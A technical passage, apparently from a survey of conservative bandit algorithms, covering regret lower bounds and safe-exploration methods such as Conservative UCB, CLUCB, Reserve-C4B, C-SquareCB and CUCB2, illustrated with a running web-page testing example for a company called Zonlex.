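Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. Fix n, K, μ0 and α, with μ0 not too close to 0 or 1. Suppose that an algorithm's expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1−α)μ0n, whatever the means of the alternatives. Then for some choice of those means, its expected regret is at least the larger of

K / ((16e+8)·αμ0) and √(nK) / √(16e+8),

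where 16e+8 is about 51.5. The second expression is the ordinary cost of learning, and the first comes from the constraint.

The proof compares problems that an agent can barely tell apart. In the plain problem, every alternative has mean reward μ0 − Δ, so the default is best. Each of the K variants changes one alternative: variant i raises the mean of alternative i to μ0 + Δ. Only plays of alternative i can distinguish variant i from the plain problem. Rewards have normal noise with standard deviation 1, so detecting a difference of 2Δ takes a number of plays proportional to 1/Δ².

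To get an exact number, suppose the algorithm's regret is at most B in every problem. In the plain problem each play of alternative i costs Δ, so the agent plays it B/Δ times on average at most, and by Markov's inequality it plays it no more than 2B/Δ times with probability at least 1/2. In variant i, every round spent on anything else costs at least Δ, so the agent must play alternative i most of the time. The proof chooses Δ so that the chance of at most 2B/Δ plays is then no more than 1/(4e), about 9%. An agent can behave this differently only if its data distinguish the two problems. A standard inequality from information theory shows that this takes at least 1/(4Δ²) plays of alternative i in the plain problem, on average. Testing all K alternatives there costs

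K × 1/(4Δ²) × Δ = K/(4Δ).

A smaller Δ increases the loss from testing but reduces the loss of about Δn from overlooking a good action. The two cases of the proof use different values of Δ.

When the tolerance is large, Δ is proportional to √(K/n), which balances the two losses at order √(nK). The constraint has no effect in this case.

When the tolerance is tight, the proof applies the constraint to the plain problem. The default is the best action there, so the agent's regret is how far its reward falls below the default's, and the constraint limits this to αμ0n. The proof sets Δ = K/(4αμ0n) so that K/(4Δ) equals that limit. To keep its regret below the stated bound in every problem, an agent would have to lose more than the limit on tests, which the constraint forbids. It therefore tests some alternative too little, and in the variant where that alternative is the good one, its regret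 is at least K/((16e+8)αμ0).

Suppose Zonlex tolerates a loss of only 0.1% over 10,000 rounds. With μ0 = 0.5, it may lose 5 in total. For four alternatives, Δ is 0.2, so each page is worth either 0.3 or 0.7. Testing one page takes 6.25 plays at a loss of 0.2 each, so testing all four would use up the 5. The theorem then gives a regret of at least 155 in some variant, compared with 28 from learning alone.

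With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the constraint raises the lower bound only at tolerances below about 0.56%. At Zonlex's tolerance of 10%, the lower bound is 28 and comes entirely from ordinary learning. The two expressions in the lower bound match the two terms in Conservative UCB's regret bound, √(nKL) + KL/(αμ0), up to constants and the logarithmic factor L, so no algorithm can have a much better worst-case order. The constants still differ widely, since the idealised run of Conservative UCB had a regret of 990 after 10,000 rounds.

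### A lower bound that depends on the default

Yang and colleagues derive a more detailed bound from known lower bounds for ordinary learning algorithms, so they don't need to construct new hard problems for the constrained setting. Removing the default rounds from any conservative algorithm leaves an ordinary learning algorithm. In some problem, its regret over m rounds is at least ξ√m, where ξ is about √K for bandits.

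The earlier calculation now works in the other direction. Exploration must reduce the budget by at least ξ√m − (αμ0+Δ0)m, for the m at which this is largest, so the default rounds must have saved at least ξ²/(4(αμ0+Δ0)). Dividing by αμ0 gives the number of default rounds, and each of them costs Δ0. For long enough runs, the regret is therefore at least of order

√(nK) + KΔ0 / (αμ0·(αμ0 + Δ0)).

Budget-Exploration and LCBCE achieve this order up to logarithmic factors. The method needs only a lower bound for the unconstrained problem, so Yang and colleagues can also apply it to reinforcement learning.

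The printed proof includes no check that the hard problem has the stated gap Δ0, but an example with that gap is easy to construct. Suppose the default is worth 0.5, one alternative is worth 0.6, and the others are worth 0.3. Distinguishing a 0.6 page from a 0.3 page takes about 1/0.3² = 11 plays, or 44 for four pages. Each play of a 0.3 page takes 0.15 from the budget, so 44 plays take 6.7. These figures match the sharper count and give the same 133 default rounds.

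With a larger gap Δ0, the agent needs fewer default rounds, because exploration makes up for its losses sooner, but each default round adds more regret. In the example, a gap of 0.01 would require 333 default rounds and give a regret of 3.3, while a gap of 0.4 would require 44 and give a regret of 18. The regret can never exceed 20, however large the gap.

The new term is smaller than the K/(αμ0) of Wu and colleagues by the factor Δ0/(αμ0+Δ0), but in the tight-tolerance case of the older proof this factor is always above 0.9, because the default's gap Δ0 is much larger than αμ0. The newer bound therefore includes the older one, apart from a constant, and also covers defaults that are close to the best action.

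### Why waiting until the last round does not help in the worst case

The proof of Wu and colleagues' lower bound uses the constraint only in round n, so the bound also holds for an agent that may fall below the floor in earlier rounds. Conservative UCB stays at or above the floor in every round, and its regret is within a logarithmic factor of the bound. Allowing the agent to fall below the floor before round n therefore improves worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

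When the tolerance is tight, both constraints give the same total allowance, and the stricter one makes half of it available by the middle of the run. Tests run at that point can still inform the remaining n/2 rounds. The delay therefore changes the regret only by a constant factor, so the worst-case order is the same under both constraints.

The bound of order nK/B from Lattimore, for an agent whose regret against the default may not exceed B, leads to the same penalty. A constraint on the final total allows B = αμ0n, and substituting this gives

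nK / (αμ0n) = K/(αμ0).

The length of the run cancels out, because a longer run brings a proportionally larger allowance. Lattimore's full result covers every way of favouring some actions over others. Let Bᵢ be the worst-case regret against action i. Up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a list of values below n exactly when each Bᵢ is at least the sum of n/Bⱼ over all other actions. With K alternatives and a default, treating all actions equally gives √(nK) for each. If one value is constant, all the others must grow in proportion to n. Wu and colleagues strengthen the part about the default, since their bound holds even if the agent knows μ0.

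*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* gives a version with explicit constants for two actions. If the expected regret against the default never exceeds B, and B is below √n/30, then the regret against the other action is at least n/(330B) in some problem. For a million rounds and B = 10, this lower bound is about 300.

These bounds assume that the default is a single action. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies a default that chooses at random and gives every action a probability of at least p. It proves that an agent can keep its expected regret against this default to at most 1, with regret of order √n/p against the best action, up to logarithmic factors. The agent learns about all the actions while following such a default, because the default tries them all, which is impossible with Zonlex's single page.

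### An algorithm that explores early

Lattimore's algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, takes the target values Bᵢ as inputs. In each round it plays the action with the highest value of

average + √( (4/m)·ln(n²/(Bᵢ²·m)) ) − Bᵢ/n,

where m is the number of times the agent has played that action, and a negative logarithm counts as zero. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, as in UCB. The last term marks an action down by an amount that adds up to Bᵢ over the whole run, so actions with small targets have an advantage. MOSS, the algorithm it modifies, uses the same target for all of them.

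Lattimore compared the two in simulations of 5,000 rounds. With ten actions and increasing targets, the unbalanced version did better when the best action was one of the two it favoured most, and worse otherwise.

In their comparison, Wu and colleagues set the target of each alternative to √(nK) + K/(αμ0) and the target of the default to nK divided by that sum. In a run of 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1, these targets are 280 and 143. The default's target is well below the permitted final loss of 500, but Lattimore's theorem guarantees only that the loss stays within 252 times the target.

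These settings hardly restrain the algorithm at the start. After one play each, the bonus is about 5.8 for the default and 5.3 for the alternatives. A second play of the default lowers its bonus to 4.0, so the agent soon returns to the alternatives. It tries all five actions within the first few rounds, when Conservative UCB would still be saving for its first trial. This early exploration explains both the agent's low average regret in the simulations and its early violations of the constraint.

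Early exploration might reduce Zonlex's earnings more than it does in the simulation. The five simulated actions are worth 0.46 on average and the floor rises by 0.45 per round, so even an agent that played all five equally often would stay close to the floor. If the three poor pages were worth nothing, the average would be 0.22, and after 100 rounds of equal play the company would have earned 22 against a floor of 45.

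## Choices described by features: linear and neural reward models

Conservative UCB estimates the mean of each alternative separately, so the agent learns nothing about the other pages from trying one. With 1,000 candidate pages and a tolerance of 10%, the agent would need 10,000 rounds just to show each page once. If the best page depends on the visitor, the agent would have 50,000 means to learn with 50 kinds of visitor. If no two visitors are alike, it never faces the same choice twice.

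### Rewards as weighted sums

A linear model describes each action in each round by d numbers, its feature vector x, and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them:

μ = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d·x_d.

The agent doesn't know the weights θ, but they are the same for every action and every visitor, so it has only d numbers to learn. A feature can describe the page, the visitor or both together, such as whether the page shows the product the visitor searched for. The default can also vary with the visitor. The conservative constraint then compares the agent's total with 1−α times the sum of what the default's choices would have earned. (*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same word for a stricter rule, under which every single action must earn at least 1−α of the default's reward.)

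Suppose Zonlex describes each page by two features, x = (1, g), where g measures how much bolder the page is than the current one. The default is (1, 0). With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the default is worth 0.5, a bold page (1, 1) is worth 0.6 and a plain page (1, −1) is worth 0.4.

We can picture the agent's knowledge as a region in a plane, where each point is a possible pair of weights, with θ₁ running from left to right and θ₂ from bottom to top. The agent estimates the weights by least squares, with a small penalty λ on large weights, and draws an ellipse around the estimate θ̂. If it has only ever shown the default, it knows θ₁ well and θ₂ hardly at all, so the ellipse is narrow and tall. Showing the bold page shrinks the ellipse along the diagonal. With more than two features the region is an ellipsoid, and the limits on the mean of any action are

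θ̂·x ± β·s(x), where s(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) and V = λI + the sum of xxᵀ over past plays.

The factor β sets the overall size of the ellipsoid, and s(x) is large when past plays give little information about the direction x. With λ = 1 and 99 plays of the default, s is 0.1 for the default and 1.0 for the other two pages. After 99 further plays of the bold page, its s also falls to 0.1. The plain page's s falls to 0.22, although no visitor has seen that page.

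Textbook formulas again do not apply directly, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) derived confidence sets that remain valid despite this dependence. The good event is now that the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid in every round. This event covers all actions, including any that first appear in later rounds, so the limits need no correction for the number of actions.

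### CLUCB: one worst case for the whole history

Kazerouni and colleagues adapted Conservative UCB to this model under the name CLUCB, for "conservative linear UCB". In each round the agent finds the action with the highest upper limit. It then adds the feature vectors of all its past exploratory plays to that of the proposal, which gives a total Z, and plays the proposal if

(default's reward in past default rounds) + θ̂·Z − β·s(Z) ≥ (1−α)·(default's reward in all rounds so far, including this one).

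Otherwise the agent plays the default. The expression θ̂·Z − β·s(Z) is the lowest total that any weights in the ellipsoid would give. Conservative UCB uses the lowest plausible value for every page at once, but here a single set of weights has to apply to the whole history. If the agent has shown the bold page and the plain page equally often, an error in θ₂ raises the estimate for one and lowers the estimate for the other by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

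On the good event, the test ensures that the constraint holds in every round. The constraint lets CLUCB fall behind the default by the fraction α, so Kazerouni and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that CLUCB performs no worse than the default.

CLUCB updates its ellipsoid only after exploratory rounds, which simplifies the analysis but leaves some information unused. In the example, knowing that the default action's mean reward is 0.5 would reduce the ellipse to a vertical line at θ₁ = 0.5.

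The regret has two parts. In exploratory rounds it is at most that of ordinary linear UCB, which is of order d√n up to logarithms. Each default round adds the default's gap. To count the default rounds, Kazerouni and colleagues look at the last one, as in the proof for Conservative UCB. If the agent has explored m times by then, counting the rejected proposal, the number T0 of earlier default rounds satisfies

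αμ0·T0 ≤ C√m − (αμ0 + Δ0)·m, with C = 8d(B√λ + σ)·ln(2m/δ),

where B limits the length of θ and σ the size of the noise. The factor d is a product of two square roots. One comes from β, which grows like √d. The other comes from the values of s(x), which add up to at most about √(dm), because each play makes its own direction less uncertain.

As with Budget-Exploration, the peak of the right side does not depend on n. The resulting penalty is, up to logarithms,

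d²Δ0 / (αμ0·(αμ0 + Δ0)).

Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order. For K unrelated alternatives, the formula has K in place of d², so with five features and 1,000 pages, the linear model replaces 1,000 with 25. With more than about 30 features, the linear model would not reduce the penalty, but it would still let the agent deal with new visitors.

The theorem's constants are so large that its limit on default rounds is about 130 million for four features, B = σ = λ = 1, δ = 0.001 and the usual values of μ0, α and Δ0.

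### How the penalty depends on the tolerance

Later papers disagree about how CLUCB's penalty depends on α, partly because the original theorem obscures it. The printed theorem gives the penalty as a "constant" times the default's gap, divided by αμ0. This "constant" also depends on α, since its formula has αμ0 + Δ0 in the denominator, so the penalty only appears to scale as 1/α. In the first version, from 2016, Kazerouni and colleagues wrote this factor into the theorem and also left it in the constant. Counting it twice makes the penalty almost seven times too large in the worked example. The proofs in both versions lead to the expression above.

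For a default that varies with the visitor, the theorem uses its lowest mean as μ0, its largest gap Δmax in the numerator and its smallest gap Δmin in the denominator:

d²Δmax / (αμ0·(αμ0 + Δmin)).

Garcelon and colleagues report a dependence on 1/(αμ0)², which follows from this formula when Δmin is zero, as it is when the default is the best choice for some visitors. Exploration can't earn more than the default in those visitors' rounds, so in the worst case exploration rebuilds the budget only at the rate αμ0.

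| Default's gap | Penalty at α = 10% | Penalty at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every visitor | 13d² | 32d² |
| between 0 and 0.1 | 40d² | 160d² |

Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the penalty by 2.4 in the first case and by four in the second.

Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on 100 actions with four features each, drawn at random so that every mean was positive. The default was the tenth-best action, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB played the default for an initial period, which was shorter for larger values of the tolerance α, and then its regret per round approached that of linear UCB. CLUCB met the constraint at every tolerance tested, while linear UCB violated it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the tolerance was small. The problems were fairly easy, because draws of this kind usually give the default a mean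 reward of about 3, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They also fall outside the theorem, which assumes means between 0 and 1.

### When the default's reward is unknown

If the agent doesn't know the default's mean, it has to estimate both sides of the test. In the version that Kazerouni and colleagues give for this case, the agent explores if

(lowest total for its exploratory plays and the proposal) + α·(lowest total for its default plays) ≥ (1−α)·(highest total the default could have earned in the exploratory rounds and this one).

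This algorithm is called CLUCB2, but Garcelon and colleagues later gave that name to a different one. The agent now also learns from default rounds, and it keeps only the weights that lie in every ellipsoid so far. It also needs to know a positive lower bound on the default's mean reward. The penalty rises to order d²Δmax/(αμ0)² even when the default is never the best choice, which would make the first row of the table the same as the second.

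This test is more cautious than necessary because the left side uses the least favourable weights for the exploratory plays and the right side uses the most favourable weights for the default, although both sides depend on the same θ.

### Charging twice for the same error

Cheng shows how much the separate comparison can underestimate a play's effect on the budget. Suppose an alternative is identical to the default, and the agent knows only that their common mean lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.1, the separate comparison gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the agent would have to save before playing the alternative. In fact, playing it adds α times the mean to the budget, which is at least 0.04. The gap between these two lower bounds is 0.18, or 1−α times the width of the interval.

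Cheng avoids this by putting limits directly on the contrast between an action and the default,

z = x − (1−α)·x₀,

where x₀ is the default's feature vector. The product θ·z is the change in the budget when the agent plays the action. For the bold page z is (0.1, 1), which gives 0.15, as in the first table of budget changes. The lower limit on this change is θ̂·z − β·s(z). With separate limits, the agent would subtract β·(s(x) + (1−α)·s(x₀)) instead. The avoidable charge is therefore exactly

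β·( s(x) + (1−α)·s(x₀) − s(z) ).

It is never negative, by the triangle inequality. It is large when the two actions share most of their features, because their errors then largely cancel in z.

Cheng's algorithm, Reserve-C4B, keeps a certified budget in one of two ways. Both start from the optional reserve.

After each play, the agent adds the contrast's lower limit to the carried ledger and never revises that entry. If it deducts 0.70 for its first trial of an unfamiliar page, the deduction remains even if later data show that the trial lost no reward.

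The refreshed ledger also sums the contrasts of all past plays and the proposal, and computes a new lower limit for that sum from the current ellipsoid. The agent then uses the higher of the new limit and the carried one. It needs both because a new ellipsoid may extend beyond an old one, which can make the new limit lower than the carried one.

In each round, the agent considers the alternatives that would keep the reward budget non-negative and plays the one with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward. If there are none, it plays the default action.

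The safety proof is by induction. It assumes that after the previous round the ledger was at most the true budget, including any reserve. On the good event, the new contrast's lower limit is at most the true change, so the carried figure remains at most the true budget. The refreshed figure is a lower limit on the same budget, so the higher of the two is also at most the true budget. The agent plays an alternative only if this higher figure is non-negative, and playing the default never reduces it, because the default's mean is never negative.

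Cheng tested the methods in simulations with five features, a default worth 1 and 32 new candidates in every round. Each of the 256 episodes started with 20 past observations and ran for 200 rounds, with α = δ = 0.05. The past observations were either diverse or came only from the default. The results below are for a setting where candidates differ little from the default, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and there is no reserve. "Fallback" is the share of rounds in which the agent played the default, and rewards are relative to the default's.

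| Method | Fallback, diverse history | Reward | Fallback, default-only history | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits, carried | 88.2% | 1.008 | 94.1% | 1.001 |
| Separate limits, revalued each round | 81.6% | 1.012 | 83.8% | 1.003 |
| Contrast, carried | 19.4% | 1.056 | 91.8% | 1.001 |
| Contrast, refreshed | 0.5% | 1.061 | 12.1% | 1.019 |
| Linear UCB, no constraint | 0% | 1.061 | 0% | 1.027 |

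The formulas explain most of the pattern. With a typical diverse history, the agent subtracts about 0.90 for uncertainty in the first round under separate limits, but only 0.14 under the contrast. A good candidate improves the budget by up to 0.14, so under the contrast it almost offsets that subtraction immediately. Under separate limits, the agent needs about 28 default rounds before it can choose the same candidate.

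When the history contains only the default, the two deductions are 1.09 and 0.70. Most of the uncertainty then concerns features that the default lacks, so comparing the candidate with the default can't remove it. The agent has to accept large deductions for some of its first trials. These deductions remain under the carried ledger, but under the refreshed ledger the agent recovers them as it learns. Revaluing the history with separate limits helps much less, so the improvement to 12.1% depends on using both ideas together.

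None of the constrained methods broke the constraint in any of the 36 settings, while linear UCB broke it in 16.4% of episodes in the table's default-only setting. The constraint still reduces reward considerably when candidates vary widely and only the default has a history. In the most extreme such setting, the refreshed method earned 1.198 times the default's reward, compared with 1.350 times for linear UCB. All the simulated rewards were exactly linear, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they aren't.

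### Learning without confidence limits

A bold page might attract new visitors but annoy regular ones. A weighted sum can miss such effects unless someone has chosen the right features, while a neural network can learn these effects from data. But *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) points out that a general prediction method does not come with the confidence sets that safe linear algorithms need.

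In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) replace the ellipsoid with a "regression oracle", any method that predicts an action's outcome from its features and updates after each observation. They assume that the oracle's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in some class by at most R, and that this class contains the true function.

They also work with costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. The agent's total cost must stay at or below 1+α times the default's. This can be much stricter than the constraint on rewards. If a default earns 0.9 per round and we count the missing 0.1 as its cost, a 10% tolerance allows an average loss of 0.01 per round instead of 0.09.

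Without upper limits the agent can't use UCB, so it chooses at random by inverse gap weighting. With K actions, one whose predicted cost is g above the lowest prediction gets probability 1/(K + γg), and the action with the lowest prediction gets the rest. With four actions, γ = 100 and predicted costs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the probabilities are about 85%, 7%, 4% and 4%. In the first algorithm, C-SquareCB, γ grows with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds, so the choices are nearly uniform at first and increasingly favor actions with low predicted costs.

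After drawing a proposal, the agent adds up its predicted cost, the average predicted costs of past exploratory rounds, the known costs of past default rounds and an allowance for error,

16·√( m·(R + ln(4/δ)) ),

where m is the number of past exploratory rounds. It plays the proposal if the sum is within 1+α times the default's total cost. The allowance covers two kinds of error. The squared errors of the predictions, measured against the true means, add up to at most about 2R + 16·ln(8/δ), so the errors themselves add up to at most √m times the square root of that. The luck of the random draws adds another term of order √m.

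The allowance is large in short runs. With δ = 0.05 and R = 1 (the smallest R the theorem permits), it is 37√m. If the default incurs a loss of 0.5 per round, the tolerance is 10% and the first trial turns out no better than the default, the agent has to wait until about round 740 for its second trial.

Writing c₀ for the default's lowest cost, Deb and colleagues prove a regret of order

√(nKR) + KR / (αc₀·(αc₀ + Δ0)),

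leaving out the terms in δ. The number of actions K is back, because the agent must spread its random choices over all of them. For neural networks they show that R grows only like ln n, so the penalty grows slowly with the length of the run, whereas CLUCB's does not grow at all. They summarise it as K/α, which is accurate only when the default's gap stays well above zero. Otherwise the dependence is on 1/α², as for CLUCB. The neural result also requires networks with a width of order n⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ units for a run of 5,000 rounds.

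The second algorithm, C-FastCB, trains the oracle with a logarithmic loss. Ignoring logarithms, its regret bound replaces n in the first term with L*, the total loss of the best possible choices. If the best choice has a loss of 0.01 in each of 5,000 rounds, L* is 50, and the square root in that term is ten times smaller than it would be with n.

Deb and colleagues also extend both algorithms to a default with unknown costs, but the modified test uses a noisy reading of the default's cost in every round, even when the agent chose another action. To run this test, Zonlex would need an outside estimate of what each visitor would have done on the old page.

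The experiments used six classification datasets, each turned into a bandit problem of 5,000 rounds. The agent names a class and incurs a loss of 0.01 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong, but it isn't told the right answer. The default always names the same class. Both neural algorithms, using networks of width 100, had lower regret than CLUCB on all six datasets, averaged over ten runs. In a separate test with widths from 10 to 1,000, C-SquareCB's regret on the mushroom dataset stayed below 250, out of a possible 4,950. So the enormous width in the theorem seems unnecessary in practice.

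The comparison somewhat favours the neural methods, because Deb and colleagues searched over three step sizes and seven exploration settings for each of them but only five settings for CLUCB. They report that their algorithms kept to the constraint on four datasets at tolerances from 2% to 10%, over 100 runs, while the same algorithms without the safety test sometimes broke it. However, the default is weak. If all classes are equally common, guessing at random is wrong no more often on average than always naming the same class, so early exploration uses little of the budget. The paper doesn't state whether the experiments kept the factor of 16 in the allowance, so the safety results may come from a less cautious test than the one in the proof.

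## Returning to the default less often

Conservative UCB plays the default far more often than the constraint requires. Garcelon and colleagues showed this by simulating an informed version that knew the true budget and rejected a proposed action only if playing it would break the constraint. Over 10,000 rounds, the informed version's regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while Conservative UCB's was much higher.

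In the example with four pages, each play of the 0.6 page adds 0.15 to the true budget and each play of a 0.4 page subtracts 0.05, so showing all four pages once leaves the budget unchanged. An agent that knew this would need the default for a few rounds at most, when the poor pages came first, but Conservative UCB plays it about 11,500 times.

No real agent can match the informed version, which knows what an untried page will do to the budget before showing it, so any learning agent has to save some budget first. But the lower-bound argument gave only about 133 default rounds for a similar problem, ignoring constants, so most of the 11,500 default rounds could be avoidable. Garcelon and colleagues tighten the estimate of past rewards, let the agent choose among all safe actions, and consider a constraint that applies less often. They call the algorithm with the first two changes CUCB2 when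 actions are unrelated and CLUCB2 when rewards are linear.

### One error term for all past plays

Conservative UCB values every past play at the action's current lower limit. For an alternative with Tᵢ plays, their total value is the sum of the rewards received minus Tᵢ widths, or √(L·Tᵢ). The certified budget makes this deduction for every alternative, as if all the averages were too high at once. But some will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel in the total.

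Garcelon and colleagues therefore put a single limit on the error of the total. Each reward from an alternative differs from that action's mean by some noise, and the noise averages zero whatever happened before. The agent is like a gambler who moves between fair games. The gambler may choose the next game by looking at earlier results, but this can't make the expected winnings anything other than zero. Mathematicians call such a running total a martingale, and Freedman's inequality, from 1975, limits how far it strays. After m plays of alternatives, the sum of the rewards is within

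ψ(m) = σ·√(2m·ln(3m²/δ)) + ⅔·ln(3m²/δ)

of the sum of the means, except with a probability of about δ over the whole run. Here σ measures the size of the noise. If R is the total reward received from alternatives and T0 the number of default rounds so far, the agent may play the proposal J in round t if

R − ψ(m) + μ0·T0 + ℓ(J) ≥ (1−α)·μ0·t.

The constraint still applies to the mean rewards, and the observed rewards serve only as evidence about them. On the good event, the left side is at most the true total, so the earlier safety argument still works. The good event now requires both the limits for the next action and the error term for the past to hold. Each can fail with probability δ, so the agent should use δ/2 for each to get the theorem's overall guarantee of 1−δ.

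The saving is largest when the agent has played all the alternatives equally often. With m/K plays each, the old deductions add up to

K·√(L·m/K) = √(K·L·m),

whereas the new one grows like √m apart from the logarithm. The ratio is about √K. Suppose the agent has shown each of the four pages 1,000 times, with δ = 1/10,000 and σ = 1. Conservative UCB subtracts 250 for each page, or 1,000 altogether, and the single term is 482. With 100 alternatives, the old deduction would be about ten times the new one. For linear rewards, the ellipsoid leads to a deduction of order √(dm), so the saving there is about √d. If nearly all the plays are of one action, there is little to cancel and little to save.

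If we repeat the idealised run with four pages under the new test, the largest amount that the default rounds have to cover falls from about 575 to 210.

| Rule | Default rounds | Regret after 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | 11,500 | 1,860 |
| The same with a single error term | 4,200 | 1,140 |
| Ordinary UCB | 0 | 700 |

The new test can be stricter at the start because it can assign past plays a negative value. After one trial the error term is 11.4, so the agent counts a page that earned at most 1 as a loss of more than 10. Its second trial then has to wait until about round 240, compared with round 20 under Conservative UCB. Since no mean is negative, the agent can safely replace a negative value of R − ψ(m) with zero, which removes the delay. Garcelon and colleagues do this in their test for checkpoints but not in the printed test for every round. In the example,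 this choice changes when the default rounds occur but not their total number, which depends on the later peak.

The theorem for CLUCB2 doesn't show the √d saving. Its regret bound has the same order as CLUCB's, although the constant in the limit on default rounds falls from 114 to at most 48. Garcelon and colleagues attribute this to the lower limit on the next action, which still depends on d, but their proof discards that term. The √d factor comes from exploration itself. In the earlier analysis, exploration could use up to 2C√m of the budget, half for lost reward and half for uncertainty about the size of the loss. A single error term shrinks only the second half, so the peak of the curve can fall by a factor of four at most, however many actions there are. The lower bounds of Yang and colleagues also rule out a better order in the worst case, so any improvement must be in the constants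 or on easier problems.

### Choosing among the safe actions

Conservative UCB tests only the action that UCB proposes in each round. If that action fails the test, the agent plays the default, even if another alternative would have passed. Suppose UCB proposes a page whose lower limit is still zero, while another page has a lower limit of 0.3. The first would take 0.45 from the certified budget and the second only 0.15. With 0.2 in the budget, the agent could show the second page and learn something, but Conservative UCB returns to the default.

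In 2016, an ICML referee asked why the agent doesn't play the action with the highest upper limit among those that satisfy the constraint. Wu and colleagues replied that they had considered this rule and that it was safe, but that it might fail because the optimistic choice might not build up the budget fast enough to explore the other actions.

They preferred a different fallback, which the paper also describes. When the proposal fails, the agent plays the action with the highest lower limit. The default's lower limit is μ0, so an alternative replaces it only when the agent is confident that the alternative is at least as good. Such a play adds at least αμ0 to the budget and loses no more reward than the default would.

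This rule is hard to fault, but it rarely applies. In the idealised run of Conservative UCB, the lower limit of the 0.6 page passes 0.5 after about 7,500 plays. The agent last plays the default when that page has had only about 3,000 plays, so the rule would not have replaced any default rounds. Wu and colleagues argued that it could improve the worst-case bound only by a constant factor, and told the referees that new experiments showed very modest gains. They promised to include those experiments, but the final version of the paper includes none for this rule.

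The objection to the referee's proposal depends on whether the default competes with the safe alternatives, which neither side specified. Suppose it does not, and one page has a mean reward of exactly 0.45. Showing that page leaves the budget unchanged. Once the agent knows the page's mean precisely, the page is always safe, and the agent could show it forever without building up the budget to try the best page.

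In each round, CUCB2 finds all the alternatives that pass the test and plays the one with the highest upper limit, provided that this limit is at least μ0. Otherwise it plays the default. It therefore stops playing the 0.45 page as soon as the page's upper limit falls below 0.5. If the referee meant to count the default as one of the actions, with its known mean as its upper limit, CUCB2 is the same rule.

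Garcelon and colleagues proved a regret bound for it in the linear case, and the main step of the proof also works for unrelated actions. Any alternative the agent chooses has an upper limit of at least μ0, and on the good event its mean is at most two widths below that limit. It therefore falls short of the default by at most two widths, which shrink as the agent plays it more. Excluding the first play of each action, these shortfalls total at most 4√(L·Tᵢ) for alternative i and at most 4√(KLm) over all m plays of alternatives.

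Now take the last round τ in which UCB's proposal failed the test. Rearranging the failed test gives

αμ0·τ ≤ μ0 + (total shortfall of the alternatives against the default) + 2ψ(m).

Ignoring logarithms, the right side is of order √(Km), and m is less than τ. Therefore αμ0·τ is at most of order √(Kτ), so τ is at most of order K/(αμ0)². After that, every proposal passes and the agent behaves like ordinary UCB. With four pages, this is 1,600 rounds, ignoring constants.

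This answers the worry that the agent might never save enough, as long as the default competes. It doesn't show that the rule reduces regret. Garcelon and colleagues' bound for a fixed default has a penalty of order

d²Δ0/(αμ0)²,

while CLUCB's is d²Δ0/(αμ0·(αμ0+Δ0)). For the usual values the new penalty is three times larger. UCB's own proposals look at least as good as the best action, so the older proof could count on exploration to earn the extra Δ0 per round. An alternative that merely looks better than the default gives no such assurance. If we treat K unrelated actions as a linear problem with K features, the theorem even gives K², whereas the argument above gives K. The paper refers to its appendix for a treatment of unrelated actions, but the appendix contains no such derivation.

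Garcelon and colleagues also state that the new choice is never worse than the old one, because the chosen action looks better than the default. This claim is stronger than what they prove. For example, each time a page worth 0.46 replaces the default, it adds 0.01 to the true budget instead of 0.05 and increases the regret by a further 0.04. With the simple confidence width, the page's upper limit stays above 0.5 for about 54,000 plays, so the agent could keep choosing it for a long time when UCB's proposal is unsafe.

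A favourable case is just as easy to construct. In an example from the paper, the second-best action has no noise and the agent knows in advance how noisy each action is. The agent soon learns that this action is better than the default and can use it to build up slack faster. Experiments are needed to show how often the good cases outweigh the bad ones.

### What the simulations found

Garcelon and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on problems with ten actions and rewards of 0 or 1. They drew 70 sets of means at random between 0.25 and 0.75, made the fourth-best action the default, and ran each problem 40 times with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The results below come from the problem in which CUCB2 had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB.

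| Change to Conservative UCB | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|
| Single error term | 43% |
| Choice among safe actions | 12% |
| Both (CUCB2) | more than 51% |

The two changes seem to work almost independently. If they were fully independent, together they would leave 0.57 × 0.88, or 50%, of the original regret, which is close to the simulated result. The idealised calculation for the four pages gave a 39% reduction for the single error term, so the 43% reduction is roughly as expected. CUCB2 came much closer to the informed version. None of the algorithms that check the budget in every round broke the constraint, but ordinary UCB often broke it early on.

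Choosing the highest upper limit among the safe actions also worked much better than Wu and colleagues' preferred fallback. This is good evidence for the referee's idea, at least on problems of this kind. The authors selected the least favourable of the 70 problems, so typical gains were larger, and the average results were close to those for the most favourable problem. The length of the run is less certain, because the text gives a million rounds but the published plot's axis ends at 100,000. The percentages depend on this length, since the extra regret from the constraint matters less as ordinary regret accumulates.

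With linear rewards, the relative benefits of the two changes were reversed. The simulations used 30 actions with 100 features each, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sixth-best action as the default. In the least favourable of 70 problems, choosing among the safe actions reduced regret by 38% compared with CLUCB, and adding the single error term brought no further gain. Garcelon and colleagues suggest that CLUCB's lower limit already accounts for how the actions' errors are related, so the single error term has less to improve. It did help on average across all the problems.

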